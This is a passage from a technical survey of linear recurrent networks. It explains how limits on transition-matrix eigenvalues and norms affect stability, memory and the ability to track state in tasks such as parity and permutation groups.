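# Expressivity and stability in linear recurrent networks: how limits on eigenvalues and norms restrict what they can learn

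## Linear recurrences, eigenvalues and state tracking

A linear recurrent network, or linear RNN, is a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory, called its state. At each step it multiplies the old state by a matrix and adds a term that depends on the new item. Language model developers adopted linear RNNs because they need relatively little computation on long texts. A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, compares each new token (a word or piece of a word) with all the earlier ones, so its total computation grows with the square of the text's length. A linear RNN does the same amount of computation for every token, so its total grows only in proportion to the length. Linear RNNs include state-space models, which come from control theory, and linear attention, which began as a simplification of the transformer.

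According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), some linear RNNs can follow a changing state in ways that a transformer cannot, but their bounded state limits them on tasks that demand a lot of recall. Linear RNNs also multiply their state by matrices thousands of times, which may make its values blow up or shrink towards zero. Designers therefore restrict the matrices that a network may use, mostly through their eigenvalues or their norm. Some of these restrictions also prevent a network from doing very simple computations, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even.

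### The update, and why it trains in parallel

Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, write one layer of such a network as

```
hₜ = A(xₜ)hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ)
yₜ = dec(hₜ, xₜ)
```

Here xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the state (a list of d numbers), A(xₜ) is the d × d transition matrix, and b(xₜ) is the additive input term. The decoder, dec, turns the state into the layer's output and usually contains a small neural network. "Linear" refers only to the state. A and b may depend on the input in complicated ways, but neither depends on h, so the update is an affine map, which is a multiplication followed by an addition. A full model stacks many such layers, with nonlinear operations between them. Some designs use a matrix as the state, and every column then usually follows the same recurrence with the same A.

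Writing A₁ for A(x₁) and so on, three steps give

```
h₁ = A₁h₀ + b₁
h₂ = A₂A₁h₀ + A₂b₁ + b₂
h₃ = A₃A₂A₁h₀ + A₃A₂b₁ + A₃b₂ + b₃
```

The input at step 1 affects the state at step 3 only through the product A₃A₂. After a thousand steps, its contribution is b₁ multiplied by 999 matrices, with the newest on the left. The order matters because swapping two matrices generally changes the product. So what a linear RNN can keep in memory, and for how long, depends largely on the products of the matrices its design permits.

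The same algebra makes training fast. Applying the step (A₁, b₁) and then the step (A₂, b₂) has the same effect as applying the single step (A₂A₁, A₂b₁ + b₂), which is no bigger than either. A computer can therefore merge steps 1 and 2 at the same time as 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8, then merge the resulting pairs, then the fours. Eight steps take three rounds, and T steps take a number of rounds proportional to log T. This method is called a parallel scan. An older kind of recurrent network, with an update such as hₜ = tanh(Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ), can't merge steps this way, because each step adds another nested tanh and no expression of fixed size can replace them. Its steps have to run one after another, which wastes hardware that can perform thousands of operations at once.

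In practice, the scan is not enough on its own. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, use one but keep the intermediate states in the chip's small, fast memory to avoid writing them all out. This is hard to do for networks with large matrix states. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, split the sequence into chunks of typically 64 or 128 tokens, do most of the computation within each chunk in parallel, and pass the state from one chunk to the next. They also explain why almost nobody uses unrestricted transition matrices. For a state with d rows and n columns, multiplying by a full n×n matrix takes on the order of dn² operations per step, while rescaling each entry separately takes on the order of dn. Even without considering stability, this extra computation is reason for designers to favor diagonal matrices, or the identity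 matrix plus a small correction.

### Eigenvalues and norms

An eigenvector of a matrix A is a nonzero vector v that A only rescales, so that Av = λv. The number λ is the eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries. An eigenvalue of 0.9 shrinks its eigenvector by a tenth, and an eigenvalue of −1 reverses it without changing its length. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, which for real matrices come in pairs that correspond to a rotation. A rotation of the plane by an angle θ has eigenvalues cos θ ± i sin θ, both of absolute value 1.

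Two numbers summarize how a matrix treats lengths. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, and it decides what happens in the long run when the *same* matrix acts again and again. The spectral norm ("norm" for short, unless another kind is named) is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector in a *single* application. The norm is never smaller than the spectral radius. For symmetric matrices the two agree. For others they can lie far apart, as here:

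```
A = | 0.5   2.0 |
    | 0     0.5 |
```

The matrix A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, so applying it repeatedly shrinks every vector toward zero eventually. The vector can grow first, because the norm of A is about 2.12. For example, A sends (0, 1), which has length 1, to (2, 0.5), which has length about 2.06, and the length does not fall below 1 until the fifth application. If the network's matrix changes with the input, even eventual decay is not guaranteed. Alternating A with its transpose, which has the same eigenvalues, makes some vector grow about 4.5-fold every two steps. Keeping the norm of every matrix at or below 1 prevents this growth, because the norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms.

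A direction in the state is contractive under a transition that shrinks it, neutral under one that keeps its length, and expansive under one that stretches it. A neutral direction can still change, since reflections and rotations also preserve length. For diagonal networks, Shakerinava and colleagues distinguish one further case, drift, in which the multiplier is exactly 1 but the additive term is not zero. A drifting coordinate preserves the size of its old content but grows without limit if the network keeps adding to it.

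### Automata and reversible changes

State tracking means working out the current state of a system from the sequence of changes made to it. The standard model is the finite automaton, which has a finite set of states, a starting state and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. The sets of strings that finite automata can recognize are called regular languages. One example is (11)*, the set of even-length strings of ones.

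A change is reversible if the state before it can be worked out from the state after it. Flipping a light switch is reversible, but pressing a master "off" button is not, because the light ends up off whether it was on or off before. If all the changes in a system are reversible, they and their combinations form a group, meaning that combining any two gives another member of the group, one member does nothing, and each has an inverse that undoes it. Tracking the system then amounts to a group word problem, in which the input is a sequence of group elements and the answer is their running product.

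Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite automaton can be decomposed into a cascade of groups and resets. Resets are easier than groups for a linear RNN, which can multiply the old content by zero and write the new content through b. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses this decomposition to prove that even a linear RNN restricted to non-negative eigenvalues can recognize every aperiodic language, meaning every regular language whose automaton contains no group with more than one element. Most of the theory about eigenvalues therefore concerns groups.

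The smallest nontrivial group has two elements, "flip" and "leave alone". Its word problem is parity, which means deciding whether the number of ones so far in a string of zeros and ones is odd. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) describes two solutions whose state is a single number. The first adds up the ones (A = 1, b = xₜ) and leaves the decoder to take the remainder after division by 2. The total can reach t after t steps, so storing it takes up to log₂(t + 1) bits, and the decoder has to learn a function that keeps alternating between 0 and 1 as the total grows. The second solution keeps the state h in the set {0, 1} by leaving h unchanged on a zero and replacing it with 1 − h on a one, so that A(1) = −1 and b(1) = 1. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the state starts at 0 and becomes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the final 1 correctly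 indicates an odd number of ones.

Only the second solution works in finite precision, where each number has a fixed number of bits however long the sequence is. It depends on a negative multiplier, and Grazzi and colleagues prove that any finite-precision linear RNN that solves parity at all lengths must have at least one eigenvalue that is negative or not real. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) instead let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the sequence length, arguing that a fixed number restricts every architecture too severely. A result proved under one of these assumptions may not hold under the other.

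Counting the 1s in an input modulo 3 can be done with three states arranged in a ring, where each 1 moves the system to the next state. A linear RNN can represent these states as three points on a circle and rotate its state by 120 degrees at each 1. The rotation matrix has eigenvalues −0.5 ± 0.87i, which again have absolute value 1. A real diagonal matrix cannot perform this rotation, because it can only stretch, shrink or reverse each coordinate separately.

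### Permutations, and three grades of difficulty

The symmetric group Sₙ contains all the ways of rearranging n objects. S₂ is parity again, S₃ has 6 elements and S₅ has 120. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate S₃ with a fragment of a program. It starts from x, y, z = 0, 1, 2, then swaps x with y, then y with z, then x with y again, and the task is to give the final value of x. By hand:

| Command | x | y | z |
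|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| swap x, y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| swap y, z | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| swap x, y | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 2, and the three commands together amount to one swap of x and z. A linear RNN can do the same by holding the three values as its state and multiplying it by a permutation matrix for each command. The matrix that swaps x and y has the eigenvalues 1, 1 and −1. It preserves the sum of x and y and flips the sign of their difference, so it is a reflection. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) takes such swaps beyond toy problems, using transcripts of Python sessions to test state tracking under the next-token prediction that trains language models.

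Order matters in S₃. After the first two commands the values are 1, 2, 0, but in the reverse order those commands would give 2, 0, 1. A group in which order never matters is commutative (or Abelian), and the standard example is counting modulo any number. S₃ is not commutative, but it can be decomposed into commutative pieces. Suppose the swaps are numbered 0 for x and y, 1 for y and z, and 2 for x and z. One counter records whether the number of swaps so far is even or odd. A second counter, modulo 3, adds the number of the incoming swap if the first counter is even before that swap, and subtracts it if odd. For the three commands above, the second counter reads 0, then 0 − 1 = 2, then 2 + 0 = 2. The swap count is odd, so the final 2 correctly identifies the exchange of x and z. After an even number of swaps, the second counter identifies a rotation of the three values instead. Each counter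 is commutative by itself, and order matters only because the second counter's update depends on the first.

A group that can be broken down in this way into a finite chain of commutative pieces is called solvable. S₅ is not solvable, because removing its even–odd counter leaves A₅, the group of 60 even permutations, which is not commutative and cannot be broken down further. Merrill and colleagues compare three groups with 60 elements each, so that size cannot explain any difference between them: addition modulo 60, which is commutative; A₄ × ℤ₅, which is solvable but not commutative; and A₅, which is not solvable. They also give an everyday version of the S₅ problem, in which a model reads a text such as "swap ball 1 and 3, swap ball 3 and 5" and must say where ball 5 ended up. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, neither a transformer with a fixed number of layers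 nor a linear RNN with real diagonal transitions can solve this problem for texts of every length.

These statements concern expressivity, meaning what a model can compute with some setting of its weights. Learnability concerns which of those computations ordinary training finds. Shakerinava and colleagues report that multi-layer diagonal networks often fail to learn non-commutative groups that they can express in theory. The usual experimental test is length generalization, which means staying correct on sequences longer than those used in training. Grazzi and colleagues, for example, trained on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 40 to 256. A model that has only learned a shortcut for short strings tends to fail on the longer ones.

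### The main designs

*Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021) introduced S4, whose transition matrix is the same at every step, whatever the input. Gu and Dao instead used a diagonal transition that depends on the input. In the simplest case, their layer reduces to hₜ = (1 − g)hₜ₋₁ + gxₜ, where the gate g lies between 0 and 1 and sets the fraction of the old state that the new input replaces. *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (2023) introduced GLA, which similarly multiplies each row of a matrix state by its own gate.

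DeltaNet's state stores associations between keys and values, which are vectors that the layer computes from the input. When a key k of length one arrives, the layer looks up the value stored under k and replaces a fraction β of it with the new one. The resulting transition matrix, I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, changes the state only along k. It is a generalized Householder matrix, which is the identity at β = 0, a projection that erases the direction k at β = 1, and a reflection at β = 2. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) multiplies this matrix by a gate α, so that the layer can also clear the whole state at once. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each coordinate its own decay rate and replacement rate. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) performs several DeltaNet updates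 per token, which multiplies several Householder matrices together.

| Design | Transition matrix | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | one fixed matrix, from a normal matrix plus a low-rank one | complex; absolute value below 1 at the usual starting values |
| Mamba | diagonal, entries exp(Δ(x)λᵢ) with Δ(x) > 0 and λᵢ < 0 | real, between 0 and 1 |
| GLA | diagonal, entries αᵢ(x) | real, between 0 and 1 |
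| DeltaNet | I − βkkᵀ, with β between 0 and 1 | 1 in all directions but one, 1 − β in that one |
| Gated DeltaNet | α(I − βkkᵀ), with α and β between 0 and 1 | α in all directions but one, α(1 − β) in that one |
| RWKV-7 | diag(w) − k(a ⊙ k)ᵀ, with a between 0 and 1 and w between 0.55 and 1 | real, between about −0.45 and 1, at most one of them negative |
| DeltaProduct | (I − β₁k₁k₁ᵀ)(I − β₂k₂k₂ᵀ)…, with β up to 1 or up to 2 | real or complex, absolute value at most 1 |

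The symbol ⊙ stands for entrywise multiplication, and α, β, k, w and a all depend on the input. *M²RNN* (2026) notes that positive eigenvalues are typical of Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, and the table shows that GLA and the original DeltaNet share the restriction. This restriction is a design choice and is easy to undo. Grazzi and colleagues widen the eigenvalue range from [0,1] to [−1,1] by replacing each diagonal entry s with 2s − 1, or β with 2β, while the norm stays at or below 1. Yang and colleagues mention the same option for Gated DeltaNet in a footnote. Peng and colleagues write that they allow only some of the possible negative eigenvalues in their large RWKV-7 models because they saw instabilities in training.

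RWKV-7 is also the row in which the difference between eigenvalues and norm matters in practice, because its matrix is generally not symmetric. For example, with two coordinates, if w is close to (1, 1), a is close to (1, 0) and k points midway between the axes, the eigenvalues are close to 0.5 and 1, within the stated range, but the norm is about 1.14. Peng and colleagues prove that long products stay bounded if a does not change over time. For the changing a that they actually use, they report only that they have seen no problems. The symmetric factors in DeltaNet and DeltaProduct keep the norm at 1 or less for any input.

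The designs in the table also differ in whether they always forget. Every direction in a GLA or Gated DeltaNet state shrinks a little at each step, though a gate can come very close to 1. DeltaNet leaves all directions but one unchanged. Yang, Wang and colleagues found that DeltaNet generalized poorly to sequences longer than those it had trained on, where GLA did better, and they suspected that the lack of decay was the cause. *Gated Delta Networks* reports retrieval tests on models of 1.3 billion parameters in which each approach has a weakness. In recovering a passkey from 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet scored 98.8% and Mamba-2, whose state decays steadily, scored 30.4%. In finding a number in a 4,000-token "haystack", DeltaNet scored 18.6%, Mamba-2 56.2%, and Gated DeltaNet, which can decay its state or keep it nearly intact, 92.2%. These are tests of recall, and the models differ in more than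 decay, so the figures are only suggestive.

The conflict is sharper for state tracking, as the parity counter shows. The counter works because its multiplier is exactly −1. If the multiplier is −0.9 instead, each 1 in the input sends h to 1 − 0.9h, and the values for "odd" and "even" move closer together. After a hundred 1s they differ by less than 0.00003, which is too little for 16-bit numbers of that size to resolve. Remembering a state for an unlimited time requires directions that do not shrink. But such directions also preserve every rounding error and stray input that lands in them, and a multiplier even slightly above 1 in magnitude makes these errors grow, so directions that shrink are safer over long sequences.

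## What a norm limit guarantees, and what it costs in memory

A linear RNN applies its multipliers at every step, so even one close to 1 can have a large effect over a long sequence. Over 1,000 steps, a multiplier of 1.01 enlarges a number about 21,000-fold, while 0.99 shrinks it to about 0.00004 of its original size. A one percent difference is therefore enough for one part of the state to dominate the rest or become negligible.

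Training involves the same repeated multiplication. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how much the error would change if some number in the network changed slightly. To find how the state at step 1 affected an error at step 1,001, the training algorithm works backwards from the error, multiplying by the transposes of the same thousand transition matrices. If each matrix shrinks a direction by 1%, only 0.00004 of the signal reaches the early state, and the network hardly learns from it. If each stretches it by 1%, the signal from the distant past outweighs everything else. These problems are called vanishing and exploding gradients. For a linear network with one fixed matrix, *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) proves that gradients over long spans vanish if the largest eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value, and that they can explode only if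 it is above 1. A common remedy for exploding gradients is clipping, which scales a gradient down whenever it exceeds a set size, but clipping can't stop the state itself from exploding or restore a signal that has vanished.

### Why limiting eigenvalues is not enough

The usual stability argument for state-space models also concerns a single fixed matrix. Rusch and Rus (2024), in *Oscillatory State-Space Models*, write the matrix as M = SΛS⁻¹, where Λ is diagonal and holds the eigenvalues. Then M² = SΛS⁻¹SΛS⁻¹ = SΛ²S⁻¹. The inner factors cancel, so only powers of the eigenvalues remain, and these stay small if no eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value. But if the next token brings a matrix with different eigenvectors, the inner factors no longer cancel. Alternating a matrix with its transpose can then make a state grow even if all their eigenvalues are zero, as here:

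```
A = | 0  2 |     B = | 0  0 |     AB = | 4  0 |
    | 0  0 |         | 2  0 |          | 0  0 |
```

Applying either A or B twice in a row turns any state into zero. But B turns (1, 0) into (0, 2), and A turns that into (4, 0). A network that alternates between them therefore multiplies this state by 4 every two steps, and by more than a million after 20. Limiting the eigenvalues of each matrix can't prevent this growth, because they are all already zero.

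The danger is visible in the norms of A and B, which are both 2. If every norm is at most 1, no product of the matrices can lengthen a vector, so no input's contribution grows beyond its original size. The additive terms can still make the whole state grow. If each has length at most c, the state's length after t steps is at most its starting length plus tc. *pLSTM* (Pöppel, Freinschlag and colleagues, 2025) derives the same kind of linear bound for a linear RNN that runs over images and graphs. If the norms are instead at most some γ strictly below 1, the bounds on the contributions form a geometric series, and once the starting state has faded, the state's length stays below c/(1 − γ), which is 100c for γ = 0.99. Gradients also can't explode on their way back through the steps, because a matrix and its transpose have the same spectral norm. Mamba, GLA and DeltaNet get this protection from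 an eigenvalue limit alone, because their transition matrices are symmetric.

A spectral norm of at most 1 is sufficient for stability but not necessary. Pöppel and colleagues instead limit the largest sum of absolute values in any column, a norm that bounds products equally well. The matrix [[1, 1], [0, 0]], which moves whatever is in either of two slots into the first, has a spectral norm of about 1.41, so a spectral limit of 1 rules it out. But its columns each sum to 1, and multiplying non-negative matrices whose columns sum to 1 gives another such matrix. *Rational Transductors* (Mohri, 2026) attaches a small linear RNN to a transformer and uses such matrices to add long numbers. The state has to hold the carry, which each pair of digits sets to 1, sets to 0 or leaves unchanged. After training on numbers of 10 to 40 digits, the model added 1,000-digit numbers without error.

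A norm limit also forbids temporary amplification, which can be useful. *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studies linear networks that receive a brief pulse and must reproduce its size after a delay. One solution keeps the pulse in a single direction that barely decays. Another starts with a faint pulse and passes it along a chain of directions, amplifying it at each link, so that activity stays low until readout. With N links and a delay of τ, the total activity can fall to the order of τ/N. The networks optimized most strongly for low activity were also the most sensitive to noise, since amplification acts on noise too. The study concerns neuroscience and uses continuous time, but its results suggest that the solutions a norm limit excludes are often fragile.

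### What builds up when an eigenvalue nears one

Even below the limit, long memory has side effects. Take a single coordinate, hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + xₜ, and let the inputs be independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

```
hₜ = xₜ + λxₜ₋₁ + λ²xₜ₋₂ + …
variance of hₜ = 1 + λ² + λ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − λ²)
```

The state's variance is about 50 at λ = 0.99 and about 500 at λ = 0.999. The state grows even larger when inputs resemble one another. A constant input of 1 drives it to 1/(1 − λ), which is 100 at λ = 0.99, so its square reaches 10,000. In *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) found that the error at the beginning of training rose sharply as they moved the starting eigenvalues closer to 1.

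The state also becomes very sensitive to λ itself. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, call this the curse of memory. The network uses the same λ at every step, so changing it slightly changes every past update whose trace is still in the state, and a longer memory holds more such traces. Write sₜ for the derivative of hₜ with respect to λ. It follows the recurrence sₜ = λsₜ₋₁ + hₜ₋₁, so it accumulates something that is already an accumulation. For the random inputs above, its mean square is (1 + λ²)/(1 − λ²)³, which gives these values:

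| λ | Variance of the state | Typical size of the state | Typical size of its derivative | Effect of changing λ by 0.0001, relative to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 16 | 0.07% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 7.1 | 500 | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 500 | 22 | 16,000 | 7% |

None of these multipliers exceeds 1, so this problem is separate from instability, and a norm limit doesn't remove it. Zucchet and Orvieto point out that orthogonal matrices may remain hard to learn for this reason, even though they prevent vanishing and exploding gradients.

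A dense matrix spreads this sensitivity over all its entries, because each entry typically affects every eigenvalue, while a diagonal matrix concentrates it in the eigenvalues themselves. Zucchet and Orvieto trained networks to imitate random linear "teachers" whose eigenvalues had a chosen magnitude. As that magnitude approached 1, networks with dense matrices did worse than a diagonal design with only a tenth as many parameters. When they converted the dense design into the diagonal one a feature at a time, most of the gain came from splitting the matrix into small independent blocks. The error surface was about equally steep for both kinds of network, but in the diagonal ones the steep directions lined up with a few individual parameters. Adam, a standard training algorithm that adapts the step size for each parameter, could then take small steps for those parameters and larger ones for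 the rest. This is a reason besides speed to prefer diagonal matrices, although state tracking needs richer ones.

### The Linear Recurrent Unit

The diagonal design in that experiment was the Linear Recurrent Unit, or LRU, which Orvieto and colleagues built to find out why state-space models handle long sequences so well. Each coordinate of its state follows

```
hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + γuₜ
λ = exp(−exp(ν) + iθ)
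γ = √(1 − |λ|²) at the start of training
```

where uₜ is the coordinate's input, and training adjusts ν, θ and γ. The factor γ cancels the growth in variance, so a coordinate starts with a variance of about 1 whatever its λ. This has a price. At |λ| = 0.999, γ is about 0.045, so each new input enters at less than a twentieth of its size. A state of limited size that holds traces of hundreds of inputs has little room for any one of them.

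The double exponential deals with the sensitivity. The magnitude of λ is exp(−exp(ν)), which lies between 0 and 1 for every ν, so no training step can make the recurrence unstable. The magnitude also changes more slowly with ν as it approaches 1. Changing ν by 0.01 changes the magnitude by about 0.00095 at 0.9, 0.0001 at 0.99 and 0.00001 at 0.999. Given the sensitivities in the last column of the table, the same step in ν changes the state by about 0.7% of its typical size in all three cases. The cancellation works this well only for independent inputs. Zucchet and Orvieto show that scaling and reparameterization together don't fully control the growth when successive inputs are correlated, as they are in text.

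Orvieto and colleagues tested each ingredient on the Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with long sequences. In Pathfinder, a network reads an image pixel by pixel and decides whether a line connects two points. A linear RNN with a dense matrix did no better than chance. A diagonal one with λ in exponential form reached 65.4%, and forcing the magnitude of λ below 1 raised accuracy to 93.5%. On PathX, a 16,000-pixel version of the task, accuracy stayed at chance until they added the factor γ and started training with small angles θ, which raised it to 94.2%. On an image classification task, accuracy without the stability limit began to fall once the largest starting magnitudes passed 0.9, but with the limit it improved up to 0.99. In these experiments, the limit lengthened the usable memory because it let eigenvalue magnitudes get close to 1 without exceeding it.

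The angle θ remains hard to learn. Zucchet and Orvieto show that sensitivity to it explodes as the magnitude nears 1, and that the obvious correction, making the angle's parameterization depend on the magnitude, makes learning worse. They suggest that this may be why complex eigenvalues haven't been useful in most recent state-space models. Errors in the angle also accumulate, so after t rotations the state's angle is off by t times the original error. Counting modulo 3 requires a rotation by exactly 120 degrees with a magnitude of exactly 1, where the sensitivity is worst. The LRU can't reach a magnitude of 1, and its transition is the same for every token, so its success on long image sequences is evidence that it can forget slowly, not that it can track state.

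### Networks that preserve length exactly

Some earlier designs did preserve length exactly in every direction. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so its norm is 1 and all its eigenvalues have magnitude 1. A unitary matrix does the same for complex vectors. In *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks*, Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio (2015) multiplied together several unitary matrices that are fast to apply, including diagonal rotations, Fourier transforms, a fixed permutation and reflections of the kind that DeltaNet performs at β = 2. Applying the product to a state of n numbers takes on the order of n log n operations, compared with n² for a full matrix. Unlike a linear RNN, their network applied a nonlinear function after every multiplication. They proved that gradients can't explode as long as the slope of that function never exceeds 1. The proof only bounds the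 gradients from above, so they may still vanish.

The unitary network's most striking result was on a copying task, in which a network reads ten symbols, waits through a long run of blanks and then reproduces the symbols. It solved the task with delays of 100, 200, 300 and 500 steps. The LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, did better than memoryless guessing only at 100 steps. The two networks did about equally well on a second task, adding two numbers far apart in a sequence. *Tunable Efficient Unitary Neural Networks (EUNN) and their application to RNNs* (2016) reports that networks restricted to a smaller family of unitary matrices learned to copy faster than networks that could represent every unitary matrix. In *Cheap Orthogonal Constraints in Neural Networks* (2019), the orthogonal network was the only one compared that converged fully on copying with a delay of 2,000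 steps.

Copying after a fixed delay is close to an ideal task for a network that never loses anything. *Associative Long Short-Term Memory* (2016) describes a variable-length version of the task, on which the unitary network did worse. The suggested reason is that the network could not pause, since the same rotation acted on its state at every step. Most current linear RNNs can pause because their transition depends on the token. DeltaNet's, for example, becomes the identity at β = 0. Perfect retention also takes up space, and Helfrich and Ye (2019) argued in *Eigenvalue Normalized Recurrent Neural Networks for Short Term Memory* that a state which keeps all its input may waste capacity. They added a second state whose transition matrix has eigenvalues inside the unit circle, so that old inputs fade and new ones replace them. Rusch and Rus later offered dissipative and volume-preserving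 versions of their model, and found that which did better depended on the data.

*On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies* (Vorontsov, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2017) tested constraints ranging from strict orthogonality to none. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches certain perpendicular directions. The largest is the norm, and in an orthogonal matrix all of them are 1. The experiments confined them to the interval from 1 − m to 1 + m and varied the margin m. For the copying task, the network had no nonlinear function, which made it a linear RNN with a fixed matrix. With delays of up to 1,000 steps, it learned faster with wider margins. With a delay of 10,000, margins above 0.001 slowed it down, and without any limit it failed to learn. This is plausible because 1.001 to the power of 10,000 is about 22,000, while 1.01 to the same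 power has 44 digits. On the adding task, with sequences of 1,000 steps, a nonlinear network failed to beat a constant guess within 2,000 training epochs both under strict orthogonality and without any limit. An orthogonal solution may exist and still be hard to reach if training can move only through orthogonal matrices. However, the margin that helps depends on the sequence length, and if a network has to run for an unlimited time, its norm can't safely exceed 1 by any amount.

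### Contraction and short memory

The opposite choice is to keep the norm strictly below 1. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call a recurrent network stable if, for some fixed λ < 1 and whatever the input, every update shrinks the distance between any two states to at most λ times its previous value. For a linear RNN, this means that every transition matrix has a norm of at most λ. They prove that such a network behaves almost like one that reads only a window of recent inputs.

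Suppose that a second copy of the network starts from an empty state k steps before the end, while the original has been running all along. If each additive term has a length of at most 1, the two states differ by at most 1/(1 − λ) when the copy starts, and each step then multiplies the difference by at most λ. To bring it below ε, it is enough that

```
k ≥ log(1/((1 − λ)ε)) / log(1/λ)
```

For ε = 0.01, this takes 66 steps at λ = 0.9, 917 at 0.99 and about 11,500 at 0.999. Nothing before the window can change the state by more than 0.01, so an ordinary feed-forward network that receives the last k inputs could make nearly the same predictions. Miller and Hardt extend the argument to training by showing that gradient descent finds nearly the same weights for the full network and the windowed one if the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

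Miller and Hardt also trained ordinary recurrent networks and LSTMs on text, music and travel queries, then retrained them with a stability constraint. The constraint made almost no difference to the ordinary networks. On a word prediction task, their perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 143.5 with the constraint and 146.7 without. The LSTM's perplexity rose from 95.7 to 113.2 with the constraint. Miller and Hardt argue that even this gap overstates the harm from the constraint, because on real text the unconstrained LSTM was already contractive over stretches of about 100 steps. But showing that these networks, with one recurrent layer and small datasets, made little use of distant inputs doesn't show that tasks never require them. In parity, changing one bit anywhere in the string changes the answer, so a network that reads only a window fails as soon as the string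 is longer than the window. A uniformly contractive network has the same problem in finite precision. A norm limit of exactly 1 avoids the problem because it allows reflections, which have a norm of 1.

### Bounds that hold at any length

In return for this loss of memory, contraction gives guarantees that don't weaken with length. Mohri proves several of them for a recurrence without an additive term, hₜ = M(xₜ)hₜ₋₁. Suppose that a task has true transition matrices, and that the network's learned matrices differ from them by at most ε in norm. If the learned matrices have a norm of at most γ < 1, each step shrinks the existing error to at most γ times its size and adds a new error of at most εC, where C is the greatest length of the true state. The total error is then at most

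```
εC(1 + γ + γ² + …) = εC/(1 − γ)
```

after a hundred steps or a million. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, it never exceeds 1% of C. A similar argument shows that small disturbances of the inputs, such as those from storing them in fewer bits, have a bounded effect on the state. Mohri also bounds the generalization gap, which is the difference between a model's error on its training sequences and on new ones. For N training sequences the bound is proportional to 1/((1 − γ)√N), with no dependence on their length, whereas such bounds for recurrent networks typically grow with it.

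These results are strong for tasks in which old information should fade, but they help much less with state tracking. The generalization bound compares training sequences with new ones of the same length, so it can't by itself guarantee that a model trained on 40 symbols will work on 1,000. Without an additive term, the state also shrinks at least as fast as γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, at most 0.00005 of its starting norm is left after 1,000 symbols. The outputs are then all close to zero, so the differences between them are easy to bound.

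The error bound is also uninformative when the true matrices preserve length, as they do in any group word problem written with rotations, reflections or permutations. The learned matrix shrinks every vector to at most γ times its length, so it differs from the true matrix by at least 1 − γ. Since ε is then at least 1 − γ, the bound εC/(1 − γ) is at least C, the size of the true state, and even a network whose state is always zero would satisfy it.

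Setting γ = 1 instead preserves length exactly, but the series in the bound becomes 1 + 1 + 1 + …, so the error can grow to tεC after t steps. Mohri acknowledges that rounding errors may add up linearly in this case, and relies on the learned matrices being exactly those of the group. But a construction that guarantees orthogonality doesn't set the rotation angles, which still have to be learned. For counting modulo 5, a matrix that rotates the state by 72.01 degrees instead of 72 is still orthogonal, but after 3,600 ones in the input, the state would be 36 degrees off, halfway to the position for the next count.

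In Mohri's experiment on this task, an orthogonal model trained on strings of 40 symbols was still more than 99% accurate at 1,000, where a transformer had fallen to chance. Close to 1,000 steps, the orthogonal model's state began to drift slightly with 32-bit numbers, but not with 64-bit ones. Rounding changes a 32-bit number by at most about 0.000006%, so these errors build up slowly. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format developers often use for language models, rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4%. If a network rounded its state to bfloat16 at every step and the errors all pointed the same way, they could grow as large as the state in about 250 steps. An affine update can't shrink these errors without also shrinking the differences between the states the network has to tell apart.

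## What cannot be computed with positive, real or diagonal transitions

A norm limit of 1 permits reflections and rotations, which change the state without shrinking it. Most linear RNNs still exclude them, because their designers also require non-negative or real eigenvalues, or diagonal matrices. No choice of weights lets a network with non-negative eigenvalues compute parity, or one with real diagonal matrices count modulo 3. Even complex diagonal matrices cannot solve the word problem for S₅.

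### Non-negative eigenvalues and parity

The parity counter multiplies its state by a(1) = −1 when it reads a one and by a(0) = 1 when it reads a zero. If the state starts at 1, it is negative exactly when the number of ones so far is odd, so the counter needs no additive term.

Now suppose that a(1) can't be negative, and give the network nothing but ones. Every step applies the same update, h → ah + b. Starting from 0, it produces sequences like these:

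```
a = 0.5, b = 1:   1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, …   approaches 2
a = 1,   b = 1:   1, 2, 3, 4, …            grows steadily
a = 2,   b = 1:   1, 3, 7, 15, …           grows faster and faster
a = −1,  b = 1:   1, 0, 1, 0, …            alternates
```

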